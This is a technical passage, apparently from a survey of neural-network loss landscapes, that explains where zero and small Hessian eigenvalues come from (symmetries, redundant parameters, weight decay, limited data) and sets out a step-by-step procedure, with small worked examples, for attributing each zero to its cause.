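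Kühn and Rosenow tracked all the eigenvalues of the network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs as $\varepsilon$ grew from 0 to 1. The 20 rescaling zeros stayed at zero, and the 377 eigenvalues that end up small followed $\varepsilon^2$ closely all the way to the ReLU network at $\varepsilon=1$. The three that become large deviated from this trend near $\varepsilon=0.5$. These three, one per output, arise because ReLU units have a positive average activation, which gives the output gradient a nonzero mean.

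The close fit to $\varepsilon^2$ also suggests that the eigenvectors stay inside the linear network's kernel, because the next term in the expansion, which is proportional to $-\varepsilon^4$, vanishes only if they do. With three weight layers, the cross terms no longer cancel, and most eigenvalues deviate from $\varepsilon^2$ before $\varepsilon=1$.

### Why the raised eigenvalues stay small

The $\varepsilon^2$ law doesn't guarantee small eigenvalues in a ReLU network, where $\varepsilon=1$. In the four-parameter example, the raised eigenvalue and the largest eigenvalue both equal 1 when $\varepsilon=1$.

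In wide networks, the small and large eigenvalues stay separated because $H_{\text{lin}}$ and $H_{\text{abs}}$ spread their curvature over different numbers of directions. Replacing $z$ by $|z|$ changes only the signs of the entries in the Jacobian, so the two matrices have the same trace. At $\varepsilon=1$ each supplies half of the total curvature, so the perturbation is not weak. But $H_{\text{lin}}$ concentrates its half in 60 directions, while $H_{\text{abs}}$ puts about a third of its half into the three outliers and spreads the rest over hundreds of directions. For Gaussian weights of the size that Kühn and Rosenow used, the average of the 377 small eigenvalues is therefore at most about a twelfth of the average of the 63 large ones. With $N$ inputs, $N$ hidden units and $C$ outputs, this bound is roughly $C/(2N)$, so the separation grows with width.

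### The test on CIFAR-10

Kühn and Rosenow then tested their account on the CIFAR-10 classifier with 410,880 weights. They trained it for 30 epochs to a test accuracy of 53 percent and computed the Hessian of the cross-entropy over the full training set. Training ended close to a critical point but not exactly at one.

To limit the effect of low input variance, they whitened the inputs so that the 100 directions accounting for 90 percent of the total variance each had unit variance. The other 2,972 directions then had an average variance of about 0.004.

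Their linear comparison network has the same weights but no ReLUs and no variance in the weak directions. It maps 100 inputs to ten class scores, and adding the same constant to all ten scores does not change the loss. Its Gauss–Newton matrix therefore has $100\cdot9=900$ nonzero eigenvalues and a kernel of 409,980 dimensions, which is the reference space.

For each unit eigenvector $p_i$ of the ReLU network's Hessian, they computed the overlap

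$$o_i=\|Pp_i\|^2,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the reference space. The overlap is 1 for a vector inside that space and 0 for a vector perpendicular to it. A random vector has an expected overlap of $409{,}980/410{,}880\approx0.998$, with a standard deviation of about $10^{-4}$.

Storing the full Hessian would take more than a terabyte, so they computed only the 5,000 largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Nine leading outliers had raised overlap, again because of the mean gradient. The rest of the first 900 had overlaps near zero, and later eigenvectors had overlaps near one. Together, the 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95 percent of the 900 predicted high-curvature directions, in the sense that

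$$\frac1{900}\sum_{i=1}^{5000}(1-o_i)\approx0.95.$$

With the original input variances, the coverage was 88 percent, the overlap changed gradually, and the eigenvalues did not drop sharply at the 900th.

### Near-linearity or broken symmetry?

As Kühn and Rosenow emphasize, the low overlap of the leading eigenvectors is the informative result. A random 5,000-dimensional subspace would cover only 1.2 percent of the 900 predicted directions. The trained ReLU network thus has nearly the same steepest directions as its linear counterpart, which isn't obvious in advance.

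The experiment provides much less evidence about the other 405,880 eigenvectors. Since 5 percent of the 900 directions (45) remain for them, their average overlap with the reference space is $1-45/405{,}880\approx0.9999$. It would have been 0.998 even with zero coverage, because the reference space is so large that almost any set of flat directions would lie mostly inside it.

Near-linearity explains the result without further appeal to symmetry. If changes to the linear part of the network dominate the curvature, there can be only about 900 steep directions, because a linear map from 100 inputs to nine score differences has 900 degrees of freedom. In a linear network, the directions that preserve this map are also the symmetry directions, so the overlap can't distinguish the two descriptions. A sharper test would be to predict differences within the reference space, such as which of its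 directions have the smallest eigenvalues.

The reference space splits into 383,232 architectural and 26,748 low-variance directions, but this doesn't settle the question. The second count is small mainly because the comparison network is linear. Of the architectural directions, 32,768 come from invertible matrices between layers, 350,336 from first-layer changes that later layers map to zero, and 128 from logit shifts. Many of these directions change only the weights on weak inputs, so they have little effect on the training outputs whether or not there is an approximate symmetry.

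The student–teacher experiment is better evidence for broken symmetry, since its inputs have equal variance in every direction. Kühn and Rosenow also report a convolutional example with a much smaller reference space. A linear network slides a kernel of 11 weights along its input and combines the 190 results with a second set of weights. If the input wraps around, the second set can compensate for any small change in the kernel, which gives 11 continuous symmetries. Without the wraparound, only one rescaling remains an exact symmetry, but the 11 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues still lay almost entirely in the space of the wraparound network's symmetry directions. A random vector would have an overlap of 0.055 with that space.

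### Hessian symmetries at a nearby configuration

Arjevani also compares a network with a more symmetric reference, but the symmetry in question belongs to the Hessian and need not be a symmetry of the weights. He uses "configuration" for everything that determines the Hessian's spectrum, including the architecture, the loss, the data distribution, the parameter setting and the way of measuring distances between parameters. The Hessian of a configuration is invariant under an invertible matrix $g$ if

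$$g^\top Hg=H.$$

If $g$ is also orthogonal, it maps each eigenvector to an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. A large group of such matrices forces many eigenvalues to be equal, but not necessarily zero.

One example is the small two-Gaussian classifier with two units in each hidden layer. At the minima that Adam finds, the first-layer weight vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and two of the second-layer weights can take a range of values. For most of these values, every nontrivial swap or rescaling of units changes the weights. But exchanging the two input coordinates in every first-layer perturbation leaves the Hessian unchanged, because the weights and the data distribution are both symmetric in these coordinates. Arjevani combines this exchange with others into a group of 16 transformations.

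To obtain the reference, he requires the two output biases to be equal. The network then has 17 parameters. Its Hessian has 11 zero eigenvalues and six nonzero ones, which the group forces into three equal pairs. Allowing the biases to differ adds one parameter and breaks the symmetry. One pair stays equal, the other two split, and the number of zero eigenvalues rises to 12. Breaking the symmetry here separates equal eigenvalues but makes no zero eigenvalue nonzero.

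To study a mixture of $k$ Gaussian clusters with random centres, Arjevani starts from a reference case with perpendicular centres. For a network with $k$ inputs, $2k$ units per hidden layer and no biases, only $2k-1$ eigenvalues stay away from zero at the minima he constructs. For $k=15$, this is 29 out of 1,800. Many of the other eigenvalues are already small in the reference case because their directions are only weakly aligned with the data. Replacing the perpendicular centres with random ones splits one eigenvalue of multiplicity $k-1$ into $k-1$ outliers.

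The perpendicular centres need not be very close to the original ones. A matrix whose rows are $k$ random unit vectors has singular values ranging from near 0 to about 2 for large $k$, whereas perpendicular unit vectors give singular values of exactly 1. Perturbation bounds that use only the distance between the original and perpendicular centres will therefore be loose.

Arjevani explains different features of the spectrum from Kühn and Rosenow. Breaking a function-preserving symmetry can turn zeros into small eigenvalues, breaking a Hessian invariance can turn repeated eigenvalues into clusters, and both can happen in one network. Arjevani also shows that, for hidden width $h$, the averaged Hessian at random initialization has an eigenvalue of size at most of order $1/h$ that repeats at least $(h-1)^2$ times. A network can thus have a near-zero bulk before training.

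### Symmetry breaking by weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty $\beta\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. This breaks any symmetry that changes the length of the parameter vector. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, study the effect in deep linear networks. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between adjacent layers leaves the unpenalized loss unchanged, but once the penalty is added, the matrix must be a rotation. The paper identifies three kinds of Hessian direction: steep ones that change the network's input–output map, ones that the penalty curves because it is smaller for balanced layers, and flat ones along the rotations.

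The orbit-tangent identity gives the curvatures exactly. Let $E$ be the loss without the penalty and $H_E$ its Hessian. At a critical point of the penalized loss, $\nabla E=-2\beta\theta$. For a symmetry of $E$ with tangent vector $\phi'=K\theta$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix, the identity becomes

$$H_E\phi'=-K^\top\nabla E=2\beta K^\top\theta.$$

For rescalings $K^\top=K$, so $\phi'$ has eigenvalue $2\beta$. For rotations $K^\top=-K$, and the eigenvalue is $-2\beta$. The penalty itself adds $2\beta$ to every eigenvalue.

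| Direction | Eigenvalue without the penalty term | Eigenvalue with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of a ReLU unit | $2\beta$ | $4\beta$ |
| Rotation between linear layers | $-2\beta$ | $0$ |
| Logit shift | $0$ | $2\beta$ |
| Weight on a pixel that is always black | $0$ | $2\beta$ |

For example, when $\beta<\tfrac12$, the loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2+\beta(a^2+w^2)$ has minima at $a=w=\pm\sqrt{1-2\beta}$. The Hessian at these minima has eigenvalue $4\beta$ in the rescaling direction and $2-4\beta$ in the orthogonal direction.

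Kühn and Rosenow trained with a decay strength of $10^{-4}$ but left the penalty out of their Hessian because it only shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount. This is correct at any fixed parameter setting, but the penalty also changes where training ends. At full convergence, the exact rescaling symmetries would give eigenvalues of $2\cdot10^{-4}$ in their Hessian, even though no ReLU has broken them.

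In the linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, weak weight decay reduces both weight matrices to rank 3 and leaves 17 hidden dimensions unused. Of the 400 eigenvalues that are zero without decay, 54 remain zero, 57 become $4\beta$ and 289 become $2\beta$. The 289 come from weights that connect ignored input directions to unused hidden dimensions.

As decay gets stronger, the network loses further ranks in a cascade. Ladewig and colleagues show that these transitions are continuous with one hidden layer and abrupt in deeper networks. At a continuous transition, an eigenvalue can reach zero without a continuous symmetry causing it. In the two-weight example, $2-4\beta$ falls to zero as $\beta$ approaches $\tfrac12$, where the best network becomes $a=w=0$. A small eigenvalue near such a transition therefore isn't evidence of an approximate symmetry.

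### Spectra without a gap

A cutoff can reliably separate zero eigenvalues from small ones only if the spectrum has a gap between them. Huang and colleagues computed the full spectrum for five recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each network had 64 tanh units and 4,611 parameters, and had learned to remember the latest pulse on each of three input channels. Huang and colleagues used each trained network's own outputs as the targets in the loss, so $H=G$.

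The eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between steep and flat directions. The number of flat directions depends heavily on the cutoff:

| Cutoff relative to the largest eigenvalue | Median number of flat directions | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 1,701 | 36.9% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2,896 | 62.8% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3,684 | 79.9% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 4,145 | 89.9% |
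| $10^{-3}$ | 4,418 | 95.8% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 4,565 | 99.0% |

The participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, doesn't require a cutoff. It equals $m$ when $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For these networks it was about 23, but it mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues and can't be used to count zeros.

This architecture does have some eigenvalues that are exactly zero. Each unit has one bias for its input and another for its recurrent connections, and only their sum affects the network. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount is therefore a symmetry, which gives 64 zero eigenvalues. Even at the strictest cutoff, these make up less than 4 percent of the flat directions.

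A relative cutoff can also give different counts for two networks that compute the same function. In the four-parameter example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the eigenvalues are $3.61$, $0.01$, $0$ and $0$, so a relative cutoff of $10^{-3}$ gives two flat directions. Multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $a_1$ by 10 changes the nonzero eigenvalues to about $92.3$ and $0.02$, so the same cutoff gives three flat directions.

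Stating how much output change a cutoff permits makes it easier to interpret. In experiments with convolutional networks, Huang and colleagues counted a direction as flat if moving the weights along it by 1 percent of their norm raised the output-matching loss by at most 0.05. The fraction of flat directions grew with network width and shrank with the number of image classes. This criterion measures how sensitive the outputs are, but it doesn't distinguish between flatness caused by a symmetry, redundancy or low-variance data.

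The training loss can also change substantially along a direction with a small Hessian eigenvalue if training stopped before the gradient reached zero. Huang and colleagues took 300 steps from four of the recurrent networks, each time following the flat direction in which the training loss rose fastest. The loss increased roughly tenfold, and the remaining gradient contributed 100 to 1,000 times as much to the increase per step as the curvature did. When they repeated the test with the output-matching loss, whose gradient is zero at the start, the training loss stayed within 10 percent of its initial value.

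### Small eigenvalues and late learning

Small eigenvalues can determine how quickly the last part of the error disappears. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* analyzes gradient descent with very small steps, starting close to an exact fit. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the initial errors are random with variance $\sigma_0^2$ in every direction, the average loss is

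$$L(t)\approx\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i e^{-2\lambda_it}.$$

Exact zeros contribute nothing to this sum. The term from a small positive eigenvalue starts small but decays slowly, so the smallest nonzero eigenvalue eventually determines how fast the loss falls. In the four-parameter network with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the eigenvalue $0.01$ accounts for about 0.3 percent of the initial loss. By $t\approx0.8$ it accounts for half of the remaining loss, and from then on the loss takes about 35 units of time to halve.

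The paper confirmed the prediction in a linear network. The researchers copied a teacher's weights to a student, added noise and trained the student with stochastic gradient descent. The loss fell quickly at first, then at the rate set by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

They also compared nonlinear activations. With the activation $z+\varepsilon z^2$ and Gaussian inputs, the Hessian at an exact fit again differs from the linear network's only by terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. By their formulas, a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 110 parameters and 100 zero eigenvalues. The quadratic term makes 55 of these nonzero, leaving 45.

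With the error function as the activation, the Hessian has full rank, but the bulk of its eigenvalues moved closer to zero as the networks grew. The rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue, however small, although training for a time $t$ barely reduces the errors along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are far below $1/t$.

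## A procedure for attributing each zero eigenvalue

To find the cause of a zero eigenvalue, we check which inputs give a different output when the parameters move along its eigenvector. The output may change for no input, only for inputs that the data source never produces, or only for inputs missing from the sample. These cases define three nested spaces of directions, and the dimension added at each step is the number of zero eigenvalues with that cause.

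### Five nested spaces

As before, $q$ is the dimension of the symmetry orbit at a given parameter setting, $J$ is the output Jacobian on the training inputs, and $\rho$ is the rank of the output Jacobian over all possible inputs. Let $\rho_s$ be its rank over all inputs that the data source can produce.

| Space | Dimension | What the added directions count |
|---|---|---|
| Tangents to the orbit | $q$ | Symmetry-induced zeros |
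| Null on every possible input | $p-\rho$ | Redundancy-induced zeros |
| Null on every input from the data source | $p-\rho_s$ | Data-induced zeros from narrow support |
| Null on the training inputs | $p-\operatorname{rank}J$ | Data-induced zeros from too few samples |
| Kernel of $G$ | $p-\operatorname{rank}G$ | Zeros from flatness of the loss in its outputs |

Subtracting each dimension from the next larger one gives the number of zeros due to each cause. For example, $\rho-\rho_s$ zeros come from narrow support and $\rho_s-\operatorname{rank}J$ come from too few samples.

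Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, call $\rho$ the functional dimension and $\operatorname{rank}J$ the batch functional dimension. They also give examples of parameter settings that compute the same function but have different functional dimensions, so the function alone does not determine the counts.

Under cross-entropy, the logit-shift symmetry changes the scores, so the chain would count it in the last row as flatness of the loss. Subtracting the average score from all the scores before computing any ranks avoids this. It leaves the loss, $H$ and $G$ unchanged and turns the shift into an ordinary symmetry of the outputs. The last row then adds no zeros if the scores are finite, and it adds none under squared loss either. It can still add zeros for other losses, such as a squared hinge loss, which is constant once an example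 is beyond its margin.

The correction is small but affects exact counts. A ReLU classifier with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and ten classes has 25,720 parameters and 90 rescalings, so the Jacobian of its raw scores has rank at most 25,630. Logit shifts account for another 31 dimensions, which lowers the bound to 25,599 for the centred scores.

### A network with six parameters

Let $f(x)=v^\top Wx$, where $v$ has two entries and $W$ is a $2\times2$ matrix. The output is $u\cdot x$ with $u=W^\top v$, and a small change in the weights changes $u$ by

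$$\delta u=(\delta W)^\top v+W^\top\delta v.$$

If $v\neq0$, the first term alone can produce any vector in the plane, so $\rho=2$ and four directions are null on every input. Two examples with non-parallel inputs are enough to give $J$ rank 2. Under squared loss, $G$ then has four zero eigenvalues.

The invertible-matrix symmetries of two linear layers have tangent vectors $(AW,-A^\top v)$ here, where $A$ is any $2\times2$ matrix. If $W$ is invertible, only $A=0$ gives a zero tangent vector, so the orbit has four dimensions and symmetry explains all four zeros.

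Now let $W=pq^\top$ have rank one, where $p$ and $q$ denote vectors in this example only, and let $v\cdot p\neq0$ so that the function is not zero. $G$ still has four zero eigenvalues, but the matrices $A$ with $Ap=0$ and $A^\top v=0$ form a one-dimensional space and do not move the weights. The orbit therefore has three dimensions, so three zeros are symmetry-induced and one is redundancy-induced.

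An example is the point $v=(1,0)$ and $W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, where the network computes $f(x)=x_1$ and all three weights of its second hidden unit are zero. The four null directions are increasing $v_1$ while decreasing $w_{11}$ by the same amount, and changing $v_2$, $w_{21}$ or $w_{22}$ alone. An invertible matrix can add a multiple of the first unit's incoming weights, $(1,0)$, to the second unit's. This changes $w_{21}$ but not $w_{22}$, so $w_{22}$ is the redundant direction.

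| Weights | Inputs | Symmetry | Redundancy | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ invertible | Spread over the plane | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $W$ rank one, $v\neq0$ | Spread over the plane | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| $W$ invertible | One example | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| $W$ rank one, $v\neq0$ | All on a line through the origin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $W$ rank one, $v=0$ | Spread over the plane | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

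The last three rows have the same number of zeros, but more data would remove one in the third row and none in the fifth. In the fourth row, a single input off the line would remove a zero, but more inputs from the same line would not.

### The steps

1. Choose the outputs. For squared loss, use the network's own outputs; for cross-entropy, use the centred scores.
2. List the known continuous symmetries and write down their tangent vectors. If a unit's activation satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c^k\sigma(z)$ for positive $c$, its rescaling vector has the incoming weights $w$ in their own positions and $-ka$ in the position of the outgoing weight $a$, as Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, derive. For ReLU, $k=1$. Two adjacent linear layers have one vector $(AW_1,-W_2A)$ for each entry of $A$.
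3. Stack these vectors as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. The number of nonzero singular values is $q$, and the corresponding left singular vectors form an orthonormal basis $Q$ of the tangent space.
4. Check that $JQ$ is zero up to rounding, then replace $J$ by $J(I-QQ^\top)$. In exact arithmetic the replacement changes nothing. Numerically it pushes the known zeros down to rounding level, so any other small singular values need another explanation.
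5. Compute the rank on the training inputs. Keep these inputs and add fresh ones from the same source in batches until the rank stops rising. The final value estimates $\rho_s$.
6. Add synthetic inputs, such as random noise, until the rank stops rising again. This value estimates $\rho$.
7. Compute the rank of $G$ and subtract the dimensions in the table.

In the six-parameter network with rank-one $W$ and inputs on a line, step 3 gives $q=3$. The rank on the training inputs is 1, and adding fresh inputs does not change it. Adding one synthetic input off the line raises the rank to 2, and no further input raises it above 2. Of the five zero eigenvalues, three are symmetry-induced, one is redundancy-induced and one comes from narrow support.

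Ordinary backpropagation computes each row of $J$, which is the gradient of one output on one input. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, found that for large networks or samples, the bottleneck is computing the rank, not building the matrix. With 25,720 parameters, a full $p\times p$ matrix takes about 5 gigabytes in double precision, and its size grows as $p^2$. The procedure is therefore practical for tens of thousands of parameters but not for large models.

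Using the singular values of $J$ is better than using the eigenvalues of $G$. Under squared loss, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so a relative singular value of $10^{-9}$ becomes a relative eigenvalue of $10^{-18}$, which is indistinguishable from zero in double precision. The cutoff still matters, for the reasons given in the discussion of nearly zero eigenvalues.

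### How many inputs are enough

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that, for the best possible choice of $n$ inputs, the rank rises with every added input until it reaches its maximum and then stays constant. With $C$ outputs, reaching this maximum takes between $\rho/C$ and $\rho$ inputs. Random inputs are less reliable because the rank can stall and then rise again.

For example, the unit $f(x)=a\max(0,wx+b)$ with $a=w=1$ and $b=-2$ has $\rho=2$, but it is active only for $x>2$. A standard Gaussian input exceeds 2 with probability 0.023. After 100 such inputs, the rank is still zero with probability 0.10 and below 2 with probability 0.33. Drawing the inputs with standard deviation 10 raises the probability of activation to 0.42, so it helps to use synthetic inputs of several sizes.

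Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also bound the risk of stopping too early. The input space of a ReLU network divides into regions, and within each region the same units are active. Let $\pi$ be the probability that one random input falls in the least likely region, and let $n^*$ be the smallest number of inputs that can give the full rank. If $n\ge2n^*/\pi$, then $n$ random inputs fail to give the full rank with probability at most $4/(n\pi)$. For $n^*=1{,}000$ and $\pi=0.01$, 200,000 random inputs fail to give the full rank at most 0.2 percent of the time.

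The bound is of little practical use for a network with many regions. With a million regions, $\pi$ is at most $10^{-6}$, so the theorem requires at least two million times as many inputs as a perfect choice would need. The theorem also excludes a measure-zero set of parameter settings, including those with exact copies of a unit. The argument still applies to copies, because the Jacobian remains an affine function of the input within each region.

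An upper bound is more useful. The measured rank is at most $\rho$, and $\rho$ is at most $p-q$ because the orbit tangents are null on every input. If the measured rank reaches $p-q$, the network has no redundancy-induced zeros, however few inputs we used. Dong and Cheng call a setting regular if its null directions on all inputs are exactly the orbit tangents and no rescaling has become trivial.

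*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that ReLU networks can attain this ceiling if the input layer and every hidden layer have width at least two. The largest possible $\rho$ is then the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. An open set of parameter settings attains it, but not every setting does. A measured rank below the ceiling can therefore mean either that the setting is redundant or that the inputs used don't reveal every parameter change that affects the network's function.

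In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) used 100 times as many Gaussian inputs as the largest possible rank. They measured 5,000 randomly initialized networks for each architecture. All the architectures had one output and equal input and hidden widths.

| Width | Full rank with three hidden layers | Full rank with five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
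| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The percentages are lower bounds, but they suggest that redundancy is common in deep, narrow networks even before training.

The size of a shortfall can be a clue to its cause. In networks of width $n$, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick often found ranks clustered at values about $n$ apart. They expected an inactive unit to lower the rank by $2n$, so they looked for another mechanism. But a unit in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight, so an inactive one there lowers the rank by $n+1$, which could explain the spacing.

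### A small random move

Repeating the count after a small random change to all the parameters shows whether a redundancy depends on an exact coincidence. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of inputs, the parameter space of a ReLU network consists of finitely many open sets on which the rank is constant, plus a set of measure zero. A random change almost surely ends in one of the open sets. If no input lies on a kink, a small enough change can raise the rank but not lower it.

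Both $\rho$ and $q$ must be recomputed after a random move. When two tanh units are copies, the move separates them and raises $\rho$. In the six-parameter network with rank-one $W$, the move makes $W$ invertible. The orbit then grows from three dimensions to four and the redundancy disappears, while $\rho$ stays at 2 and the number of zeros stays at 4.

The move must be large enough for its effect on the eigenvalues to be measurable. Suppose two tanh units each have one incoming weight, both weights are equal, and we change one of them by $\epsilon$. Two singular values of $J$ were zero before the change. One grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, and the other only in proportion to $\epsilon^3$. At $\epsilon=10^{-3}$, the second gives $G$ an eigenvalue below $10^{-20}$, so the units would still appear to have one redundant direction. Repeating the test with $\epsilon=0.1$ makes that eigenvalue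 about $10^{12}$ times larger.

Some redundancies survive any small move. The 2022 paper by Grigsby and colleagues has an example with seven parameters and a ReLU on the output:

$$f(x)=\max\big(0,\;e\max(0,ax+b)+f_2\max(0,cx+d)+g\big).$$

When $d$ is negative and the other parameters are positive, two bends, two slopes and a height determine the function, so $\rho=5$. The two remaining directions are the rescalings of the hidden units. When $a,b,d,e,g$ are negative and $c,f_2$ are positive, the first hidden unit only lowers a sum that is already negative, and the final ReLU removes its effect. One bend and one slope then determine the function, so $\rho=2$. Two of the five zero eigenvalues come from rescaling and the other three from redundancy. Small changes to the parameters don't affect this count, since it depends only on their signs.

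Parameters can also be redundant when every unit is necessary. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick describe pairs of units in adjacent layers that are never active together, so the weight between them doesn't affect the output. For example, let $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$, and let a second-layer unit compute $\max(0,h_2-ch_1-1)$ with $c=1$. This unit is active only for $x<-1$, where $h_1=0$, so small changes in $c$ have no effect. The network may still need $h_1$ for its other units. Grillo and Montúfar proved that deep ReLU networks can have open sets of redundant parameter settings at which no smaller subnetwork could compute the same function.

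### A finite step along the direction

The ranks describe only first-order changes, so the last check is to take a step of length $t$ along the null direction and compare the outputs before and after. In a smooth network, the output change along a null direction is at most proportional to $t^2$. If halving the step halves the change instead of quartering it, the direction is not null and the cutoff was too high.

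For a data-induced direction, the step should leave the outputs on training inputs nearly unchanged and change the outputs on other inputs in proportion to $t$. For example, suppose the six-parameter network has $W=I$ and $v=(1,0)$, and all training inputs lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. Raising $w_{11}$ by 0.1 and lowering $w_{12}$ by 0.1 then preserves the output on every training input but changes the output at $(1,0)$ from 1 to 1.1.

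For a symmetry, we should follow the orbit rather than its tangent. A straight step from $a=w=1$ along the rescaling direction changes the product $aw$ to $(1-t)(1+t)=1-t^2$, whereas multiplying one weight by $e^t$ and the other by $e^{-t}$ keeps it at 1.

We can move farther along some redundant directions than others before the function changes. In the example with $c$, we can raise $c$ without limit, but lowering it below zero makes the second-layer unit active on large positive inputs. Directions that each preserve the function can also change it when combined, as with any unit whose weights are all zero. In the rank-one example, changing both $v_2$ and $w_{22}$ by $t$ adds $t^2x_2$ to the output.

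### Comparison with the formulas for linear networks

Linear networks make a good test of the code, because the formula of Singh and colleagues gives the rank of $G$ without any sampling. For two layers, a version of it also covers low-rank weights. If the inputs span all $d$ dimensions,

$$\operatorname{rank}G=d\operatorname{rank}W_2+C\operatorname{rank}W_1-\operatorname{rank}W_1\operatorname{rank}W_2.$$

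For the six-parameter network with $v\neq0$ and rank-one $W$, this is $2+1-1=2$. With $v=0$, it is $0+1-0=1$. Both agree with the table. The formula gives only the total, so we still have to compute the orbit dimension to separate symmetry from redundancy.

To test their formulas, Singh and colleagues computed full Hessians in double precision, using images reduced to 64 inputs. The predictions matched exactly for linear networks at every sample size they tried. With tanh or ReLU units, many eigenvalues were tiny but not zero, so the rank measured at machine precision was higher than the linear formula predicts. For these networks, the formula estimates the number of near-zero eigenvalues but can't be used to count exact zeros.

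They also proved a bound for one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU units without biases. Suppose that $\tilde M$ units are active on some of the data, and that for each of them the inputs that activate it span the same number of dimensions $r$ as the whole dataset. Then

$$\operatorname{rank}G\le\tilde M(r+C-1).$$

Subtracting this from the $M(d+C)$ parameters leaves at least

$$\tilde M+\tilde M(d-r)+(M-\tilde M)(d+C)$$

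zeros. The first term counts the rescalings of active units, the second counts weights on input directions missing from the data, and the third counts all the weights of inactive units. The bound thus already contains a partial attribution, although it includes no zeros from copied units.

### Limits of the attribution

The procedure counts dimensions but does not label individual eigenvectors. All null directions share the eigenvalue zero, so a numerical solver can return any orthonormal basis of the kernel. In the rank-one example, it might return the sum and the difference of the $v_2$ and $w_{22}$ directions, neither of which is tangent to the orbit. Assigning each eigenvector to the smallest space that contains it would then give two redundancy-induced zeros instead of one, and for a typical basis it would give four. To avoid this, we can build the basis by starting with the orbit tangents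 and extending it to each larger space in turn. Alternatively, we can add up the squared lengths of the eigenvectors' projections onto the tangent space, which gives exactly $q$ for any orthonormal basis of the kernel.

If the list in step 2 omits a symmetry, zero eigenvalues due only to that symmetry are counted as redundant. The six-parameter example also depends on the list. There, as in wider linear networks, adding to $W$ a matrix whose columns $v^\top$ maps to zero leaves $f$ unchanged. If the list included these transformations, the redundant zero at rank-one $W$ would count as symmetry-induced. The split into three symmetry-induced zeros and one redundant zero holds for the group of invertible matrices, so any report of these counts should state which group was used.

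Dong and Cheng's quadratic networks show the same problem more clearly. Take two inputs and two units,

$$f(x)=a_1(w_1\cdot x)^2+a_2(w_2\cdot x)^2.$$

The six parameters affect the output only through the three distinct entries of the symmetric matrix $a_1w_1w_1^\top+a_2w_2w_2^\top$, so at least three eigenvalues are zero. The symmetries Dong and Cheng list, permutations and rescalings, explain at most two of them. By their definition, this network therefore has no regular settings. When $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive, the missing symmetry rotates the vectors $\sqrt{a_1}\,w_1$ and $\sqrt{a_2}\,w_2$ into each other. A redundancy that persists under every small random change to the parameters is a reason to look for a missing symmetry.

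The counts also apply to $G$ and not to $H$, and away from critical points the difference is large. Singh and colleagues found by computation that the full Hessian of a randomly initialized linear network has

$$\sum_{i}(M_i-m)(M_{i+1}-m)$$

zeros when the inputs span all dimensions, where $M_i$ are the layer widths, including inputs and outputs, and $m$ is the smallest of them. For widths 2, 2 and 1, the formula gives one zero. We can confirm this at $W=I$ and $v=(1,0)$ with standard Gaussian inputs and target 0. The eigenvalues of $H$ are about $3$, $2.25$, $0.55$, $0$, $-0.80$ and $-1$, while $G$ has four zeros. Conversely, $H$ can have zeros that $G$ lacks, when the residual term cancels the curvature of $G$. The chain of spaces does not include those.

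A further problem in ReLU networks is that computing $H$ by automatic differentiation misses the curvature at kinks. In the example from Arjevani, $F(w)=\mathbb E\max(0,X-w)$ for a standard Gaussian $X$, the second derivative at $w=0$ is $0.399$, but automatic differentiation gives zero no matter how many samples we average.

Under squared loss, the missing curvature is proportional to the error at the kink, so it vanishes at an exact fit. Elsewhere, omitting it can produce false zeros. Let two ReLU units compute $\tfrac12\max(0,x-w_1)+\tfrac12\max(0,x-w_2)$ with $w_1=w_2=0$, and suppose the output is too high by 1 everywhere. Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by $t$ increases the output by $\tfrac12(t-|x|)$ for $|x|<t$. The expected loss therefore rises by about $0.2\,t^2$, a curvature of $0.399$, but automatic differentiation gives zero.

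For a finite training set, the second derivative of the training loss is zero as long as no input lies exactly on a kink, but this describes the loss only until a kink reaches the next input. Arjevani used finite differences to check the missing terms. The first derivative of $F$ is minus the probability that $X>w$, so the difference between its sample averages at $w+h$ and $w-h$ is the fraction of samples between these two points. Dividing this fraction by $2h$ gives the estimate of the second derivative. With 10,000 samples and $h=0.1$, about 800 samples fall in the interval and the estimate is close to $0.4$. With $h=0.0001$, fewer than one sample is expected in the interval, and the estimate is usually either 0 or 0.5.

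## What the zero eigenvalues of trained networks turn out to be

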